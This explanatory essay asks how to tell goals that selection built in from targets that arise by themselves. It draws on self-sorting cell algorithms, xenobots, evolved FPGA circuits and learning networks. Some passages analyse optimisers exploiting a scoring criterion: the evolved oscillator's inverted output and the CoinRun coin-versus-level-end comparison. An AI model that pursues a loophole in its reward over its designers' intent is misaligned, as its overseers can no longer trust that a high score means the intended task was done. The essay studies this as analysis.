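- An insertion cell swaps with a bigger neighbour on its left, but only once everything to its left is in order.
- A selection cell tries to swap into a target position, which starts at the left end and moves one place right each time it finds a smaller number there.

The researchers then mixed cells that followed different rules, and every mixture sorted itself completely. During sorting, cells with the same rule tended to be next to each other, although no rule refers to clustering and no cell can detect another's rule. The share of neighbouring cells that were of the same kind was about 0.5 at the start and again at the end. As a control, the researchers gave both kinds of cell the same rule, so that only their labels differed.

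| Mixture | Highest share | Highest share in the control |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Bubble and insertion | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Insertion and selection | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The controls also peak above 0.5, probably because the share fluctuates as cells move and the peak is its highest value. Therefore, only a rise of between 0.04 and 0.12 needs explaining, not the whole rise from 0.5.

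Zhang and colleagues first suspected that faster cells reach the right part of the row early and gather there until the slower ones catch up. Rows of only selection cells needed about 1,096 swaps, compared with 2,449 for bubble cells and 2,483 for insertion cells. The bubble and insertion figures are nearly equal because a random row of 100 numbers has on average 2,475 pairs in the wrong order, and swapping two neighbours corrects exactly one pair.

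To test the idea, they used rows with ten copies of each number from 1 to 10, so that sorting no longer had to break up the clusters. In the two mixtures with selection cells, the clusters lasted to the end, with final shares of 0.65 and 0.70. In the mixture of bubble and insertion cells, the share peaked at 0.63 early on. The researchers concluded that differences in efficiency could explain the clustering, and wrote that both final shares were higher than the earlier peaks, but 0.65 is lower than the earlier peak of 0.72.

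Bubble and insertion cells need the same number of swaps, so efficiency in this sense can't explain why they cluster at all. A difference in when they move might explain it. In the following row of four cells, B marks a bubble cell and I marks an insertion cell. The rules allow only one swap at each step.

| Row | Neighbouring pairs of the same kind |
|---|---|
| B3, I4, B1, I2 | 0 of 3 |
| B3, B1, I4, I2 | 2 of 3 |
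| B1, B3, I4, I2 | 2 of 3 |
| B1, B3, I2, I4 | 2 of 3 |
| B1, I2, B3, I4 | 0 of 3 |

The bubble cells come together because cell 1 can move at once, while cell 2 has to wait for everything on its left to be in order. Nothing attracts one bubble cell to another. This row was chosen to show the effect, and other rows would show less of it or none, so it doesn't prove that waiting explains the average. One could test that by making bubble cells wait as long as insertion cells do and checking whether the extra clustering disappears. Similarly, in *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025), agents that wander at random form long chains, although no explicit long-range force draws them together.

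Zhang and colleagues suggest that these behaviours may "aim for" a particular value, such as a share of 0.69. The rules give little support for this. If someone broke up the clusters in a finished row by exchanging cells with the same number but different rules, the clusters would never re-form, because no cell swaps with an equal. The sorted order is much more robust. Bubble cells still sorted the row fully when one cell could no longer start a swap, and left an average of only 2.64 errors when three could not.

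A better candidate for a self-organised target comes from rows in which one kind of cell sorted in ascending order and the other in descending order. These rows started about 50% sorted and settled at 42.5%, 73.7% or 38.3%, depending on the mixture. Each kind of cell had a built-in direction, but nobody had chosen the level at which the row settled.

### Frog cells in a new form

Living cells can also reach stable forms that natural selection never favoured. Xenobots are clumps of cells, less than a millimetre across, that biologists including Michael Levin made from the embryos of the African clawed frog without altering any genes. In a version they described in 2021, skin cells taken from an embryo formed a ball, grew beating hairs called cilia and used them to swim. On a tadpole's skin, the same kind of cilia move mucus. These xenobots also closed up after an injury. Zhang and colleagues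 cite such work as evidence of what cells can do once neighbouring tissue no longer directs them.

Selection never favoured the xenobot as a whole, because no ancestor of the frog survived by having skin cells that could live as a swimming ball. The swimming is therefore not a selected function. But selection did favour most of what the xenobot's cells do, including sticking together, closing wounds and beating their cilia. On the organisational account, closing a wound could also have a function in the xenobot itself, because it helps to maintain the clump.

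The earliest xenobots, from 2020, were instead designed by a computer program. It tried many arrangements of simulated skin and heart cells and kept those that did best at tasks such as moving forward. The researchers then built some of the winning designs by hand. These designs had been selected for movement, though not by frog evolution. A biologist who found a moving xenobot of each kind in a dish couldn't tell from the movement alone that only one had a designed body.

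### A circuit with a known task

People know completely how some machines were made but hardly know how they work. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used a computer program to evolve a circuit that could tell a tone of 1 kilohertz from one of 10 kilohertz. The circuit was confined to a 10-by-10 corner of a chip, where a total of 1,800 binary settings determined which simple logical operations the cells performed. The program began with 50 random sets of settings and tested each on the real chip. To make each new generation, it kept the best set unchanged and bred 49 more, mostly from the better ones, with an average of 2.7 random changes each.

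None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. The best gave a constant 5 volts. By about generation 4,100, the output was a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. The circuit had no clock, and each cell responds within 5 billionths of a second, whereas the tones repeat every thousandth or ten-thousandth of a second.

Thompson fixed cells at constant values, checked whether the circuit still worked, and found that only 32 cells mattered. Some of those 32 had no connection through which they could affect the output, but the circuit worked less well when he fixed them. He suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects. A complete wiring diagram would therefore have left out part of the mechanism.

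The circuit's purpose is clear because the program kept circuits according to a known score. Each circuit heard five bursts of each tone. The score was a tenth of the absolute difference between *k*₁ times its total output for the low tone and *k*₂ times its total output for the high tone, where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants. Because the difference is absolute, the score hardly depends on which tone gives the high voltage. At generation 1,400 the best circuit's output was mostly high for the low tone, and by generation 2,800 it was high for the high tone. The selected circuits had that final polarity, although the program wasn't selecting for it.

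Thompson wrote that the change of polarity could have no effect on the score, but this is not quite right, because his *k*₂ is about 0.7% larger than his *k*₁. A perfect circuit therefore scores about 0.7% more if its output is high for the high tone, as it was in the final circuit. This advantage may be too small to have influenced the change, but it shows that the person who writes a criterion can overlook something it rewards.

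The score also doesn't show what the circuit detects. Both tones were square waves, so the low tone had longer pulses as well as fewer of them. A circuit that reacted to long pulses would have earned the same score as one that reacted to slow repetition, just as reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level earned the same score in CoinRun. Later tests with single pulses showed that the circuit responds to the length of each pulse. In this case, what the circuit detects could be learned from its mechanism but not from even a perfect record of selection.

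A criterion may also fail to match what its author wanted. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) tried to evolve an oscillator on a newer chip that would pulse at a chosen frequency. They scored each circuit only by how many times per second its voltage rose past 2 volts. The best circuit's output stayed high and dipped briefly at irregular intervals, an upside-down and uneven version of the pulses they wanted. Each return from a dip still counted as a pulse because the voltage rose past 2 volts.

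### Four questions about a feature's history

These cases suggest four questions that can help to separate a built-in goal from a target that arose by itself:

1. Did the feature affect what the selecting process kept?
2. Does the feature change when the criterion changes?
3. Does the feature appear when selection is turned off?
4. Does the feature return after a disturbance?

For the network, storing a pattern takes the place of selection, and the stored pattern is the criterion.

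| Feature | Affected what was kept | Changes with the criterion | Appears without selection | Returns after a disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored pattern | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Its reverse | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Small balls at the bottom of the toy | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Green balls at the bottom of the toy | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Clusters in the sorting rows | No | No | Yes | No |

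The last three questions identify the clusters as a by-product, because they form without anyone selecting rows for them and still form when half the cells sort in the opposite direction. But these questions can't separate a selected feature from a by-product that always accompanies it, so in the toy only the first question distinguishes colour from size. Rebuilding the toy so that the largest balls end up at the bottom also changes the colour there, and green balls moved to the top return to the bottom when the toy is shaken.

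An experimenter can sometimes find out which of two features matters by separating them. Adding a small red ball and a large green one to the toy would show that colour makes no difference. Langosco and colleagues did the same when they moved the coin in some of the training levels. An experimenter can't do this in the three-unit network without changing the units, because the stored pattern always comes with its reverse.

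#### When the record is missing

The first question depends most on evidence from the past. If Thompson's notes had been lost, an engineer could still have measured the chip's output, which is steady at 0 volts for tones below about 1.6 kilohertz and at 5 volts for tones above about 4.5. Those measurements would have suggested that the chip was for separating low tones from high ones, but not that the original tones were 1 and 10 kilohertz, because 1.5 and 5 would fit equally well. For most brains and bodies there is no record of which individuals survived and why, so biologists have to reconstruct the likely causes from fossils, living relatives and experiments.

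Changing the criterion requires running the selecting process again, which may be impossible. According to Whitley and colleagues, soon after Thompson's experiment the manufacturer stopped making the chips he had used. Makers of later chips kept the format of the settings secret, which delayed this kind of research until other engineers worked it out for one model.

Even where an experimenter can change the criterion, a selected feature may not change in response. If farmers stop using DDT, and resistance doesn't reduce the insects' survival or reproduction, it may remain common for many generations, although selection for resistance made it common.

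#### When a feature would have appeared anyway

Turning selection off shows whether a feature needs selection in order to appear, but not whether selection has since kept it. If random networks sometimes have a useful target and an engineer keeps the ones that do, the target was selected for, even though it first appeared by chance. A feature can also need selection in order to appear without being selected for. The green balls don't collect at the bottom without a sieve, but the sieve sorts by size, not colour.

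Disturbing a system can show whether it has a target, but it can't show whether anyone built that target in. The reversed pattern, which nobody stored, returns after a disturbance as reliably as the stored one. Many built-in features also don't return after a disturbance. For example, a broken tooth doesn't grow back, and a bottle cap doesn't return to its bottle.

A better test is to let the selecting process run again after the disturbance. When Thompson moved his final population of circuits to another part of the chip, the circuit that had been best lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and after 100 more generations the best circuit was perfect again. The process restored the ability to separate the tones, but not always with the same circuit. If Thompson had only reversed the output voltages, there would have been almost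 no selection pressure to reverse them back.

#### When there is more than one history

A learning system has several layers of history, and whether its goal appears built in can depend on which layer is examined. In the networks that McAlister and colleagues trained, the prototypes never appeared in the training data, so the data alone would suggest that nobody had built them in. But the researchers had chosen the prototypes first and made the data from them. Thompson's chip also has two layers of history. Its makers designed the cells to perform logic, but the evolved circuit used them as ordinary amplifiers, in ways a digital designer would avoid.

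Targets can also come and go while a system learns. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) follows a network as it learns six patterns. Early on, the network had only two attractors. Four more appeared later, only two of which matched training patterns, and one of the original attractors came to represent a blend of three patterns. Other attractors appeared and then vanished. Someone who knew the six patterns but not the order of events couldn't have predicted which of them the network would end up with as targets.

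Finally, selection can take over a target that arose without it. Researchers noticed that some round xenobots pushed loose frog cells into piles as they swam, and that some of the piles grew into new xenobots. Nobody had selected the round xenobots for this. In work published in 2021, the researchers then used a computer program to search for body shapes that would keep the process going for longer, and it found a C shape. Making piles was a by-product of how the round xenobots moved, but the C shape was selected for it, even though both kinds are made of the same type of cell and push loose cells together in much the same way.
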